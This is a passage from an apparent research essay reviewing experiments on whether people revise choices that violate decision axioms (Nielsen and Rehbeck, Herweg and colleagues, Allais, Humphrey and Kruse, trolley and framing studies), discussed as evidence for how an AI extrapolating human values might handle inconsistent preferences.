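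Bayle and colleagues think that complexity explains the pattern. Transitivity and irrelevant alternatives involve comparing whole gambles, whereas dominance, independence and branch independence require people to take gambles apart or mix them together. People may like such a rule in the abstract but fail to see that they have broken it, even when given the explanation. Consistency doesn't fit this account because it is the simplest axiom, but that may be because too few people chose its control.

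One of the dominance questions makes their case well. Gamble A gave a 10% chance of $1.25, a 5% chance of $9 and an 85% chance of $9.75. Gamble B gave a 5% chance of $1.25, a 5% chance of $1.50 and a 90% chance of $9.75. A has two decent prizes and B has two tiny ones, so A looks attractive. Lined up piece by piece, however, they look like this:

| Chance | A pays | B pays |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1.25 | $1.25 |
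| 5% | $1.25 | $1.50 |
| 5% | $9.00 | $9.75 |
| 85% | $9.75 | $9.75 |

Gamble B is never worse than gamble A and sometimes better. Fifty-nine people accepted the dominance axiom, which implies choosing B, and then chose A. After the explanation, 20 switched to B, 11 dropped the axiom, and 27 kept both the axiom and gamble A. Those 27 were probably tired or hadn't followed the explanation, since it is hard to believe they had a settled wish for less money. So a person who sees a conflict and doesn't resolve it hasn't necessarily decided to accept it.

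The independence axiom is harder to judge. One question offered $10 for certain or an 80% chance of $13.50, and another offered a 25% chance of $10 or a 20% chance of $13.50. Each option in the second question is equivalent to a one-in-four chance of getting the matching option in the first, so the axiom says to choose the same way in both. Many people take the sure $10 in the first question but the chance of $13.50 in the second, and they can give a reason: they value certainty, which only the first question offers. Bayle and colleagues suggest that these people are rejecting the axiom, in line with experiments by Slovic and Tversky and by Humphrey and Kruse in which arguments for it failed to persuade. But they also say that people fail to recognize these violations. The difference matters because an AI ought to respect a rejection but respond to a misunderstanding with a better explanation.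 Nielsen and Rehbeck's data look more like uncertainty than rejection. Of the 37 people who chose to follow independence and then broke it on this pair of questions, only four dropped it when shown the conflict, though doing so took only one click, and 21 changed nothing.

The online study also raises doubt about why some people followed the rule. It included a cognitive reflection test of puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. Among people who scored below average, 36% changed their choices to fit independence and 17% dropped the rule. Those who scored above average were about equally likely to do either. If people changed their choices because they understood the rule better, one would expect the more reflective people to do so more. Some of the less reflective people who changed their choices may have been deferring to the rule, or using it to settle choices they had found hard anyway.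 One participant reported switching exactly the choices that had been most troubling.

### Retirement plans, reconsidered

Benjamin and colleagues have another explanation for why participants in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment favored the axioms so strongly. A rule laid out in circles looks simple and sensible, and participants never saw a reason to break it. The control axioms didn't give them one, because a rule that gives you what you like less isn't tempting. In their own experiment, Benjamin and colleagues showed people two of their own choices and asked whether the two should match, without ever stating the axioms.

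Benjamin and colleagues asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical choices about retirement plans. In one version, a student could lock in $100,000 a year at age 35 or take a risk. Those who took the risk had an even chance of good or bad luck, and faced another choice at 50. After good luck, they could take $150,000 a year or gamble on $225,000 or $108,000. After bad luck, they could take $72,000 or gamble on $108,000 or $52,000. The students saw pieces of this plan in seven formats, such as a full decision tree, a single branch, or a plain list of final incomes with their chances. According to the axioms, the format shouldn't affect what they choose.

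When two choices disagreed, the student saw both on one screen and was asked whether the situations were "different enough that it makes sense to have different choices" or whether the choices should be the same. Students could change either choice to match the other, keep both, or switch both. The experimenters also included pairs that already agreed, to find out how often people change an answer merely because they are asked about it. Students changed 1.9% of the pairs that agreed, compared with 46% of the pairs that disagreed. Nielsen and Rehbeck had no such check.

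Students whose preferences were circular saw a different screen, which invited them to rank the options or tick a box refusing to. This is close to Arbital's suggestion of putting all the toppings in front of the person at once, and anyone who ranked the options automatically became consistent. The students' choices contained 591 circles, and they agreed to rank the options in 73% of them. Before making any choices, they had also read about a game-show winner called Ian Trantivi, whose preferences among three prizes run in a circle. Just over half said they could imagine feeling like Ian about something, but they gave this as the reason for only about 32 of their 160 refusals. More often they said they didn't know what they preferred. Circular preferences that people knowingly stand by do seem to exist, but they are rare, at least for retirement income.

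A group of 237 students came back two to four weeks later and repeated the whole procedure, in most cases with different amounts of money. Across both visits, the share of possible format inconsistencies in their choices fell from 22.4% to 8.4%, and the share of possible circles fell from 38.1% to 5.3%. Part of the improvement wore off between visits, as format inconsistencies rose from 11.0% at the end of the first to 15.1% at the start of the second.

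Reconsideration didn't reduce violations of one axiom, which Benjamin and colleagues call the irrelevance of counterfactual choices. Under this axiom, what you want at a given point shouldn't depend on whether you gave something up to get there. For example, the student who has had bad luck and must choose between $72,000 and the gamble should make the same choice whether they turned down a safe $100,000 earlier or never had the offer. Students violated the axiom 13.9% of the time at the start and 14.2% at the end.

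Nobody has explained this result. One possibility is that people who had passed up the $100,000 measure everything against it. Benjamin and colleagues worked out a simple version of that idea, which predicts that those people will take more risks, but they found about as many students moving toward more risk as toward less. The result still matters for CEV, because an AI that made these choices consistent would remove a pattern that many students kept after several chances to correct it. Having turned down a safe income may be part of what a person is choosing.

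After changing their minds, 46% of the students said they had made a mistake the first time, and another 38% picked "Answering all of these questions made me change what I want." Benjamin and colleagues count both answers as support for the axiom, reasoning that thinking had helped students understand their preferences better. Taken at face value, though, the second answer describes a constructed preference.

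If reconsidering reveals a preference that students already had, their choices on the two visits should match more often after reconsidering than before. Students made the same choice on both visits 68.1% of the time before reconsidering and 72.2% of the time after, while choosing at random would have given about 49%. The increase is too large to be chance, but it is small compared with the fall in inconsistency, so people can become much more consistent within a session without settling on answers that last until the next one.

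Benjamin and colleagues told students on screen that they had chosen one plan in one question "but" another plan elsewhere, and now think "and" would have been more neutral. They also note that the formats used the same letters for matching options, which may have hinted that the answers should match. Students explained only about 1% of revisions by saying they were doing what the experimenters wanted, but people are not always aware of this motive.

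### A conflict that survives a second look

Harbaugh, Krause and Vesterlund, in *The Fourfold Pattern of Risk Attitudes in Choice and Pricing Tasks*, found a conflict that people didn't fix. They gave 96 University of New Mexico students six gambles, each with a 10%, 40% or 80% chance of winning or losing $20 of real money. Each student did both a pricing task, stating the most they would pay to play a winning gamble or avoid a losing one, and a choice task, picking between each gamble and its average payoff for certain.

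The same people seemed to have quite different preferences in the two tasks. An 80% chance of losing $20 means an average loss of $16. Students who did the pricing task first were willing to pay a median of $13 to avoid that gamble, which suggests that they would rather take it than pay $16. But 59% of those who did the choice task first chose to pay the $16.

The students then laid all twelve of their decisions on a table and could change any of them. All but 19 of the 96 changed at least one, but the two tasks still produced different answers. At the end, 72% of the students who had started with pricing still put the price of escape below $16, and 58% of those who had started with choosing still paid the $16. In an extra group of 32 students, whose choice task resembled the pricing task more closely, 42% of those who leaned toward or away from risk when pricing a gamble leaned the other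 way when choosing.

Harbaugh and colleagues suspect that people find it hard to price gambles. People may start about halfway between the best and worst outcomes and shift the price a little toward the likelier one. That rule of thumb overprices long shots and underprices near certainties, whatever the person thinks about risk. Similarly, an AI that asks people to score each topping out of ten in one conversation and to choose between toppings in another might find two sets of preferences, one of them produced by the scoring method.

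The students could see all their answers, but the review, as Harbaugh and colleagues describe it, didn't explain how a $13 price conflicts with a $16 payment. In the retirement study, each screen identified one disagreement and included a question about it. That may be why the retirement study's review produced agreement and the students' review didn't, though the experiments differ in too many ways to be sure. Showing people all their answers is probably not enough to make them notice the inconsistencies.

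### Revising without being told

Some inconsistencies go away without anyone pointing them out. Benjamin and colleagues describe an experiment by Breig and Feldman in which people made 25 risky choices, made them all again, and then had a chance to revise. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the standard theory of rational choice under risk, the average score rose from 0.676 to 0.761. That closes about a quarter of the gap to perfect agreement, even though people could revise only some of their choices. Yu and co-authors let people revise their answers to the kind of price lists on which Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants switched back and forth.

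Practice makes people's choices more consistent even when they can't revise them. In *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024) gave 308 people the same 15 menus of gambles five times, without feedback. In the last round, 57.5% made choices that fitted a single ranking, nearly twice as many as in the first.

Crosetto and Gaudeul's result is the hardest to reconcile with the view that the explanation led people to correct their choices. Their participants chose between options that included a decoy, like white in the example above, and could keep changing their minds for 20 seconds. The decoy affected their early picks but not their final ones. Choices swayed by a decoy violate the irrelevant alternatives axiom, for which the repair effect has held up best. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants may have corrected those choices mainly because they looked at them again,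 and might have done so without any colored circles.

Before explaining anything, an AI could ask the question again a little later and check whether the person's preferences still form a circle. This takes almost no effort, and it doesn't use up the one chance to tell the person about the inconsistency for the first time. The drawback, as Nielsen and Rehbeck point out, is that when someone changes an answer without knowing what was wrong with it, an observer has no particular reason to prefer the new answer. If the person later saw the rule as well and kept the new answer, the observer would have a reason to prefer it.

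### From gambles to wishes

Gambles are convenient for this research because the experimenter can describe every option completely and everybody wants more money. The dominance questions even have a right answer. Even under these conditions, which are about as favorable as any will be, it is not easy to tell a mistake from a preference.

*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of judging whether a pattern of choices is an error, using more than 74,000 decisions by over 4,000 people. The first was to check whether people had misunderstood the options. The second was to ask how confident they were in their choices. The third was to give them similar-looking tasks with no risk, where a bad answer is objectively bad, and see whether the same patterns appeared. In one pattern, people take a sure $10 over a chance at $13.50, but go for the $13.50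 when neither amount is certain. Checking for misunderstandings gave no reason to call this an error. The riskless tasks suggested that it was one, while the confidence ratings suggested that the people who *didn't* do it were in error.

Bernheim and colleagues think the confidence ratings and the riskless tasks are both unreliable as they stand. People often report low confidence because they don't know whether a gamble will pay off, which doesn't mean they chose badly. Some also mistook the riskless tasks for risky ones. But checking for misunderstandings missed many plainly bad choices in the riskless tasks.

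Wishes about the world lack most of the features that make gambles convenient to study. Suppose someone believes that every life counts equally, but would also save their own child before two strangers. An AI could show them these two views side by side, much as Nielsen and Rehbeck did with black and gray, and the person could respond in the same four ways. The experiments suggest that many people will take a conflict seriously and change something, while a good many will leave it as it is. They also suggest that more people will give up if the session runs long, and that people will undo some of their changes in a second session.

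Here, though, nobody can line up the payoffs to show that one answer is better whatever the person wants. It was safe to assume something had gone wrong when 27 people kept a gamble that could only earn them less, but a parent who keeps both the principle and the child may have understood the conflict fully.

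## Experiments on how the explanation changes the answer

Nielsen and Rehbeck gave everyone the same kind of explanation, so their results can't show whether a different kind would have changed people's answers. Other researchers have run experiments that vary the explanation. The oldest uses a problem that the French economist Maurice Allais devised in 1952, in which sensible people break a rule and can explain why.

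### The Allais problem

Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, gives the original amounts in French francs. You choose between A and B, and then separately between C and D:

- **A:** 100 million for certain
- **B:** a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing
- **C:** an 11% chance of 100 million, otherwise nothing
- **D:** a 10% chance of 500 million, otherwise nothing

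Allais expected very prudent people to choose A and D. A makes them rich for certain, and the 1% chance of ending up with nothing makes B look reckless. With either C or D they will probably get nothing, so they may as well try for D's bigger prize.

Now suppose that a draw from 100 numbered tickets settles each gamble:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 million | 100 million | 100 million |
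| B | 0 | 500 million | 100 million |
| C | 100 million | 100 million | 0 |
| D | 0 | 500 million | 0 |

Tickets 12–100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D. If you cover up that column, the two choices are identical. Under the sure-thing principle, an outcome you would get either way shouldn't affect your choice, so anyone who picks A should also pick C. The principle is closely related to the branch independence axiom that Nielsen and Rehbeck tested.

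The conflict also shows up in the algebra. Let u(x) be how much the person values x million francs, and suppose they weight each prize by its chance. Choosing A over B means

u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.89 u(100) + 0.01 u(0),

and taking 0.89 u(100) from both sides leaves 0.11 u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0). Choosing D over C means

0.11 u(100) + 0.89 u(0) < 0.10 u(500) + 0.90 u(0),

and taking away 0.89 u(0) leaves 0.11 u(100) < 0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0), which is the exact opposite.

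Allais tried the problem on the statistician Leonard Savage during a lunch break at a conference in Paris. Savage was there to present the theory that contains the sure-thing principle, and his choices violated that principle. According to the reconstruction in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020), he then found another way of looking at the gambles, switched from D to C, and wrote that he had "corrected an error", though he still felt drawn to his original choices. Allais thought there was no error to correct. Mongin argues that Allais meant the problem as a claim about how a rational person may choose, and that economists only later treated it as a finding about how real people behave.

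Savage looked at the options again and found that he wanted something else. Dietrich and colleagues point out that he didn't start from the premise that rationality required him to choose C. The philosopher John Broome has questioned whether anyone can reason from a premise like that to actually having the required preference. An AI could explain an inconsistency in two quite different ways, by citing the rule or by presenting the options differently.

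Redrawing a choice can change people's answers even without an argument. *The effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox* reports an experiment in which the paradox disappeared when the display split the outcomes into separate parts, much as the ticket table splits A's single prize into three. So an AI that draws a diagram to help someone choose may already have determined their answer.

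### Arguing against whatever people chose

In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky had 29 people make hypothetical choices in a version of the Allais problem. They then gave those who had broken the sure-thing principle an argument for following it, and gave the rest Allais's argument for breaking it. When everyone chose again, breaking the principle was still the most common pattern. The small sample and hypothetical choices limit what this result can show.

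Humphrey and Kruse repeated the experiment with 147 people from the University of Osnabrück, who played for real money and earned about €13 each. In their version, 75 of the 100 tickets paid the same whichever option a person chose. They told people that the arguments came from economists and that nobody had to do as the economists suggested. These were the results:

| | Followed the principle afterwards | Broke it afterwards | Total |
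|---|---|---|---|
| Followed it at first | 54 | 33 | 87 |
| Broke it at first | 32 | 28 | 60 |
| Total | 86 | 61 | 147 |

The share of people who broke the principle was about 41% both before and after the arguments, but 65 of the 147 people had changed sides. Roughly equal numbers switched in each direction, so the totals don't show the changes.

Some of those 65 would probably have changed their answers without reading anything, and Humphrey and Kruse had no comparison group that simply chose again. But the direction of the changes suggests that the arguments mattered. People can break the principle by choosing A and D, as Allais would, or B and C, which nobody has a good argument for. Of the 33 people who abandoned the principle, 31 chose A and D and two chose B and C. Carelessness alone should have produced a more even split.

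In Humphrey and Kruse's experiment, Allais's argument and the reply defending the principle look about equally persuasive. Of the 87 people who read Allais's argument, 31 (36%) switched from the principle to his pattern. At most 42 people started with Allais's pattern and read the reply, and 16 of them (at least 38%) switched to the principle. Humphrey and Kruse conclude that Allais's argument was more persuasive because more people switched to his pattern, but far more people had read his argument.

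This is close to the problem that Arbital's condition about wildly varying answers was meant to detect. If each side has a decent argument that sways more than a third of its readers, the AI's choice of argument will often decide the result. Since each person read only one argument, the results can at best put limits on how many people would have followed whichever one they read.

People who had started with the B-and-C pattern behaved differently. Of these people, who numbered at most 27, 16 followed the principle after reading the case for it. Humphrey and Kruse suggest that people treat a violation as a mistake when there is no good argument for it. That might also explain some of Nielsen and Rehbeck's results, because their participants never read a defense of breaking the axioms. Before telling the pizza eater that their preferences are circular, an AI would have to decide whether to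 mention that judging each pair on a different quality is understandable.

### Taking the pressure off

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, returned to Nielsen and Rehbeck's procedure and changed the parts that critics had suspected of favoring the axioms. Their main experiment had 237 participants, mostly undergraduates, at the University of Bonn. It covered dominance, transitivity, consistency and branch independence. They made five main changes:

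- They dropped the control axioms, along with some meaningless ones that Nielsen and Rehbeck had also included, because an absurd alternative can make an ordinary rule look wise.
- They called each axiom a "choice assistant" instead of a rule, partly because Germans have a reputation for obeying rules. They also didn't tell people that their choices were inconsistent. The screen listed what the person had chosen and what the assistant would have chosen, and left them to compare the two.
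- They put all the choices relevant to an axiom in front of the person together, so that someone who had broken it twice could see the pattern. Nielsen and Rehbeck had brought up conflicts one at a time.
- They let everyone revise everything, including people who had declined the axiom and people who had never broken it.
- They picked gambles that give people a reason to break the axioms, and displayed them so that the reason was visible.

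The reason is regret. Here are three of their gambles, with the chance of each column at the top:

| | 32% | 24% | 24% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | €20 | €6 | €6 | €0 |
| Y | €15 | €15 | €2 | €0 |
| Z | €10 | €10 | €10 | €0 |

Someone who wants to avoid the worst possible regret chooses Y over X, because the worst case is taking X and missing out on €9 in the second column. They choose Z over Y, because the worst case is taking Y and missing out on €8 in the third column. But they choose X over Z, because the worst case is taking Z and missing out on €10 in the first column. Each pair brings a different regret to mind, so the choices form a circle, for much the same reason as the pizza eater's do.

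Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the person changed their choices to fit the axiom and ended up endorsing it. They called it intentional if the person went on breaking the axiom and ended up not endorsing it. One of these labels fitted 240 cases, and about 70% of those were intentional. The results for each axiom were:

| Axiom | Signed up at the start | Broke it at least once | Intentional share of clear cases | Same, counting only people who had signed up |
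|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 83% | 52% | 45% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 68% | 28% | 73% | 43% |
| Consistency | 54% | 40% | 75% | 45% |
| Branch independence | 40% | 40% | 91% | 63% |

They also classified people by their behavior across all four axioms. Of those who fitted a category, 24% never broke an axiom, 24% broke one or more only by mistake, and 52% (about 23% of all participants) broke one or more only intentionally. More than half of the participants fitted none of these categories, often because they repaired their violations of one axiom and rejected another, or did something harder to interpret.

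*The Effect of Framing on when Choices are Mistakes*, a 2023 conference abstract, describes an experiment with the same design and much the same findings. It is almost certainly an early report of this study, so it isn't separate evidence.

The transitivity result is more useful for the pizza problem than Nielsen and Rehbeck's was, because every violation here was a circle of three gambles compared in pairs. Sixty-seven people chose in a circle at least once. Eleven of them removed the circle and endorsed transitivity, 30 kept a circle and declined transitivity, and the other 26 did something less clear. In Benjamin and colleagues' retirement study, most students with circular preferences ranked the options when a screen invited them to, whereas people in Bonn had to go back and change one of their choices between pairs. It seems that a person can be willing to rank the options when asked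 and still see nothing wrong with the choices that prompted the request.

### Different displays of the same gamble

About half of the 237 people saw the gambles in a grid like the one above, with matching outcomes lined up in columns. The others saw each gamble as a separate list of prizes and the numbers that would win them. Both displays contained the same information, but earlier studies had found that regret influences choices more when people see the grid. Herweg and colleagues found no significant difference between the two displays in how often people broke the axioms or in what they did when they reviewed their choices.

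A third display made a dramatic difference. It listed only each gamble's prizes and their chances, as Nielsen and Rehbeck had done, and another 112 people used it. One of the dominance questions looked like this in the grid:

| | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Gamble 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

It looked like this in the plain list:

| | €0 | €9 | €30 |
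|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 38% | 42% | 20% |
| Gamble 2 | 42% | 38% | 20% |

The list makes it obvious that gamble 1 is better, since it offers a 4% chance of €9 where the other gamble offers a 4% chance of nothing. With the first two displays, 52% of people chose the worse gamble in at least one of the two dominance questions, but nobody did with the plain list. Violations of consistency also fell, from 40% to 27%. But violations of transitivity rose from 28% to 45%, so a display that prevents one kind of inconsistency may encourage another.

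The display had much less effect on how people responded to the violations that remained. With the plain list, 83% of clear cases were intentional for transitivity, 71% for consistency and 87% for branch independence, close to the figures for the other displays.

### Was it intentional?

The consistency figure is suspicious. The plain list tested consistency by asking the same question twice, and a different answer the second time counted as a violation. It is hard to believe that 71% of the clear cases were people who rejected the idea of giving the same answer to the same question. Some may not have cared which gamble they got, and others may have wanted to finish.

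One problem is that the labels treat doing nothing as a decision. If someone declines an axiom, breaks it, and then clicks through the review without changing anything, Herweg and colleagues call the violation intentional. They call it a mistake only if the person then changes at least one choice. About 71% of the intentional cases came from people who hadn't accepted the axiom, so those people could get that label just by clicking through the review.

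Herweg and colleagues reply that tiredness can't be the main explanation, because people changed their minds about the axiom in 29% of the intentional cases and only 3% of the mistakes. But most of that difference follows from how the cases were labeled. If someone accepts an axiom and then rejects it, the case can only be labeled intentional, while someone who accepts the axiom, repairs their choices and keeps it never has to change their mind about it. The 29% of intentional cases where people changed their minds are the study's most convincing evidence of intention, because those people actively took back a rule they had accepted.

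If the analysis includes only people who signed up to the axiom at the start, as Nielsen and Rehbeck's did, the intentional share falls by about 30 percentage points for each axiom. In an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2024) wrote that their findings also held under Nielsen and Rehbeck's approach. The 2026 version instead says that this restriction significantly shifts the result toward mistakes.

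The restricted count is better for finding out whether people who accept a rule want help following it, because someone who never accepted transitivity can keep circular preferences without breaking any rule of their own. But an AI that has to serve that person lunch still can't get a ranking from their choices, and leaving such people out of the count would make explanations look more useful than they are.

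People may also refuse to change their answer because they didn't understand the explanation. Dietrich and colleagues quote the economist Itzhak Gilboa, who counts behavior as rational for a person if they don't wish to change it when confronted with an analysis of it. By that standard, someone who doesn't wish to change because they didn't understand the analysis is rational too. An AI could reduce this problem by first asking the person to apply the rule to a new example, and treating the refusal as considered only if they get it right.

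### Three tests for a bad choice

Another approach is to look for signs of a bad choice that don't depend on what people do when they review it. Bernheim and colleagues compared three such methods and got conflicting results. They call a choice improvable if a planner would have chosen differently, given the same information as the person, full knowledge of what the person cares about, and a perfect ability to work out the best option. A person can choose badly by misunderstanding the options or by failing to pick the one that suits them best. In theory a person could also have the wrong objectives, but Bernheim and colleagues doubt that any evidence could prove this.

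**Checking understanding** assumes that the researcher knows which facts matter and can tell whether the person has grasped them. People chose between bags of colored tickets and filled in a table with the chance of drawing each color and the prize it paid. They got 11% of the tables for risky choices wrong. To find out what this check missed, the researchers looked at tasks with no risk, where one option paid more. People chose the better option 97% of the time when their table was correct and 65% of the time when it wasn't. Still, about a quarter of the choices of the lower-paying option came from people whose tables were correct. Some of them may have understood the task but distrusted their arithmetic.

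**Asking about confidence** assumes that people understand the question as the researcher means it. To test this, Bernheim and colleagues gave 600 people eight possible reasons for being unsure, each with a story about a man choosing between two social events. Four of the reasons, such as having used an unreliable mental shortcut, implied that the person might have chosen badly, and the other four, such as being nearly indifferent, didn't. For 87% of the risky choices the researchers asked about, people gave their highest rating to a reason that didn't imply a bad choice, though ties were possible. In half of the cases, that reason was that the gamble they had chosen might not pay off.

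A more precise confidence question, which asked how certain people were that they had made their best decision given their preferences and the available information, helped only somewhat. A top-rated reason implied a bad choice in 38% of risky choices, compared with 22% for the original question. An AI would therefore learn very little from hearing that someone is unsure of a choice until it asks why.

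**Copying the task without the risk** assumes that people go wrong in the copy for the same reasons as in the original. In the copy, every ticket in a bag paid the same amount, but people had to multiply to work it out. They favored the option that needed less arithmetic, much as they favored the safe option when there was real risk. This resemblance became much weaker when the researchers made it clearer that the copy involved no risk, so it is weaker evidence than it first seemed that caution about risk is itself a kind of error.

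These methods are better at showing that a choice is mistaken than at confirming that it is sound. If someone thinks the onion pizza is the mushroom one, the AI has good reason to set that choice aside. If they pass the check, the AI learns only that they didn't make that particular error. It can't use any of the three methods to determine whether a person who understands every topping should keep their circular preferences.

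### Why the experiments disagree

Nielsen and Rehbeck found that people corrected their choices almost four times as often as they rejected an axiom, while Herweg and colleagues found more than twice as many intentional violations as mistakes. The two experiments also differ on which axioms people reject. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, nobody dropped branch independence or consistency without also changing a choice, though only 74 conflicts involved those axioms. Herweg and colleagues' participants in Bonn broke these two axioms intentionally more often than any others.

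The counting method explains much of the gap, since changing it moves the figures by about 30 points for the same behavior. But the restricted figures are still mixed, and mistakes clearly outnumbered intentional violations only for dominance.

Wording probably explains some of the rest. At least 82% of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants accepted each axiom, compared with 68% for transitivity in Bonn. Both experiments used the same picture to explain transitivity, so the picture can't be responsible for the drop. The cause could be the missing control axioms, the gentler language, the worked examples about ice cream that Herweg and colleagues added, or a difference between students in Ohio and students in Bonn. So much changed at once that nobody can say which change mattered. The experiment supports the general worry that presentation affects the answer, but it doesn't show which words to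 avoid.

The choice of axioms and gambles matters too. The Bonn experiment left out the irrelevant alternatives axiom, one of the two for which Bayle and colleagues found the clearest tendency to repair violations. Herweg and colleagues also compare Nielsen and Rehbeck's gambles to optical illusions, which people want to correct once they see the trick, and say their own gambles gave people a reason to break the rule. This is plausible, but hiding the regret in the plain list didn't make people more willing to repair their violations, as it should have if visible regret were their main reason for keeping them.

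Misunderstanding is the hardest explanation to rule out, and it could have pushed the Bonn experiment and Nielsen and Rehbeck's in opposite directions. The Bonn participants had to answer questions about the instructions before each stage, but branch independence is difficult to understand. Someone who doesn't understand a rule will sensibly decline it, keep choosing as before, and be counted as an intentional violator. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, a similar person might have accepted the rule because it looked official, then changed a choice when told that it was inconsistent.

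### Pleasing the experimenter

People in experiments often try to work out what the researcher wants and provide it, which psychologists call a demand effect. This is a particular danger here because explaining an inconsistency sounds a lot like asking someone to fix it. The pressure could easily be greater when a highly capable AI gives the explanation.

Nielsen and Rehbeck relied on their control axioms to guard against demand effects, though Benjamin and colleagues thought the procedure still pushed people toward the real axioms. Herweg and colleagues removed much of that pressure by using neutral language and letting everyone revise. But they also removed the control axioms and relied on Nielsen and Rehbeck's finding that demand effects don't drive people's choice of axioms, even though that finding came from the procedure they had changed. They also repeatedly told participants in the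 instructions that they were completely free to leave everything as it was, which might have encouraged some to do so.

Humphrey and Kruse's design deals with the problem differently, by applying pressure in both directions. Of those who read the case for the sure-thing principle, 53% switched to following it, while 36% of those who read Allais's case switched to his pattern. The two arguments should have been equally successful if people had simply obeyed, so the difference shows that they weren't only obeying, though some of the switching in both groups could still have been politeness.

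Kruse ran a better check in a related experiment. Some people saw only the argument against their own choice, while others saw the arguments for both sides, which gave them no obvious way to please the experimenter. The two groups switched about equally often, which is some evidence against demand effects. The design also suggests that an AI could easily guard against such effects by presenting the case for keeping the circle as well as the case for breaking it.

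## Framing and argument in moral judgments

CEV is mostly about values, and people might answer moral questions differently from questions about gambles. They may have held views about right and wrong for years, which should make their answers steadier. But early experiments in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions* (Petrinovich and O'Neill, 1996) found that the wording and order of moral dilemmas sometimes changed people's answers, though not always by much.

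### Philosophers and runaway boxcars

A runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In the Switch case, you can divert it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one person instead. In the Push case, you can stop it only by pushing a hiker with a heavy backpack into its path. The Drop case replaces the push with a lever that drops the victim through a trapdoor. People usually judge Push more harshly than Switch. The doctrine of double effect could justify this difference, because it holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect.

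Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, gave these cases to 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each person rated Switch and one of the other two, in random order, from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). The last column below gives the effect size d, the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

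| Case | Average rating when seen first | Average rating when seen second | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |

A rating of 4 is neutral, so people rated diverting the boxcar as mildly good on average, but as very slightly bad if they had just considered Push or Drop. They seem to have been trying to be consistent. After condemning the push, they judged the switch more harshly, but after approving of the switch, they were only slightly easier on the push. As a result, 45% of people gave Push and Switch the same rating when Push came first, and only 24% did when Switch came first. If people's wish to be consistent is causing the order effect, an AI can't remove it by asking them to be more consistent.

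Philosophers were about as sensitive to order as the other academics. About 40% of them said they already had a stable opinion about the trolley problem (the usual name for these cases) and double effect, but order affected those philosophers no less. Among professors who specialized in ethics, the share who rated the two cases the same rose from 26% to 56% when Switch came second, compared with a rise from 42% to 52% among the other philosophers. The comparison included only 99 specialists, so they may not really be more sensitive to order than their colleagues, but they show no sign of being less sensitive.

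Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and to imagine other versions and descriptions of each case. These participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering, and they took a median of 98 seconds on the first case, compared with 49 for the rest. Reflection changed their answers, as only 39% rated their two cases the same, compared with 54% of the rest. But the order of the cases still affected their answers just as much.

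A minute and a half is a short time to consider whether it is right to kill someone. Participants also never learned how they would have answered in the other order, so the study didn't test what people do when they discover an inconsistency. But it does suggest that choosing educated people and telling them to think carefully is not enough.

### Lives saved and lives lost

The same participants also answered a version of a problem by Tversky and Kahneman. A disease will probably kill 800 people. One program will save 200 of them, while the other has a one-in-four chance of saving everybody and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Another version describes the same programs by how many people will die. When this problem, or a matching one about a nuclear accident, came first, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble if the options were described by lives saved and 79% if they were described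 by deaths. For the other academics, the figures were 43% and 83%.

The psychologist David Mandel has argued that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", in which case the two versions aren't equivalent. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect when the problem came second, but the effect was smaller. Each person's second problem used the opposite wording to their first, and their answers to it moved toward those the first wording had produced. Here too, people seem to have been holding on to their first answer.

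The best overall estimate of these framing effects comes from *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021), which pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. Each experiment compared positive and negative descriptions of the same moral scenario. When different people saw the two descriptions, the average effect was d = 0.50, roughly the difference between 40% and 60% saying yes on a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly. Small studies with weak results seemed to be missing from the journals, and adding 93 hypothetical studies to fill the gap reduced the average to 0.22, roughly the difference between 45% and 55%.

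An AI couldn't use either average to predict the size of the framing effect for a particular question. The philosophers' gap of 47 percentage points is far larger than both, and it comes from a big study. Also, 207 of the 243 comparisons in McDonald and colleagues' breakdown by scenario used the disease problem or a close variant, so the analysis provides little evidence about promises, loyalty or what people owe their parents.

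*It's not right but it's permitted*, a study of wording effects, describes an earlier experiment in which the moral term used in the question accounted for only about 2% of the variation in answers. Putting cases side by side can have a much larger effect. In the six studies of *Moral preference reversals*, with 719 participants, people who judged acts separately thought it worse to kill one person directly to save many than to kill one indirectly to save a few, but when they compared the two acts, they judged the indirect killing worse. Arbital's idea of showing someone all the toppings at once is therefore risky when the options are moral, because the comparison may reverse the person's judgment.

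### The transplant case

People also change their moral views when they meet a case that conflicts with a principle they hold. Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, recruited 195 people online and asked them to judge six short stories. For one group, the last story was about taking one person's organs to save five dying patients, which nearly everybody thinks is wrong. The other group's last story had nothing to do with morality.

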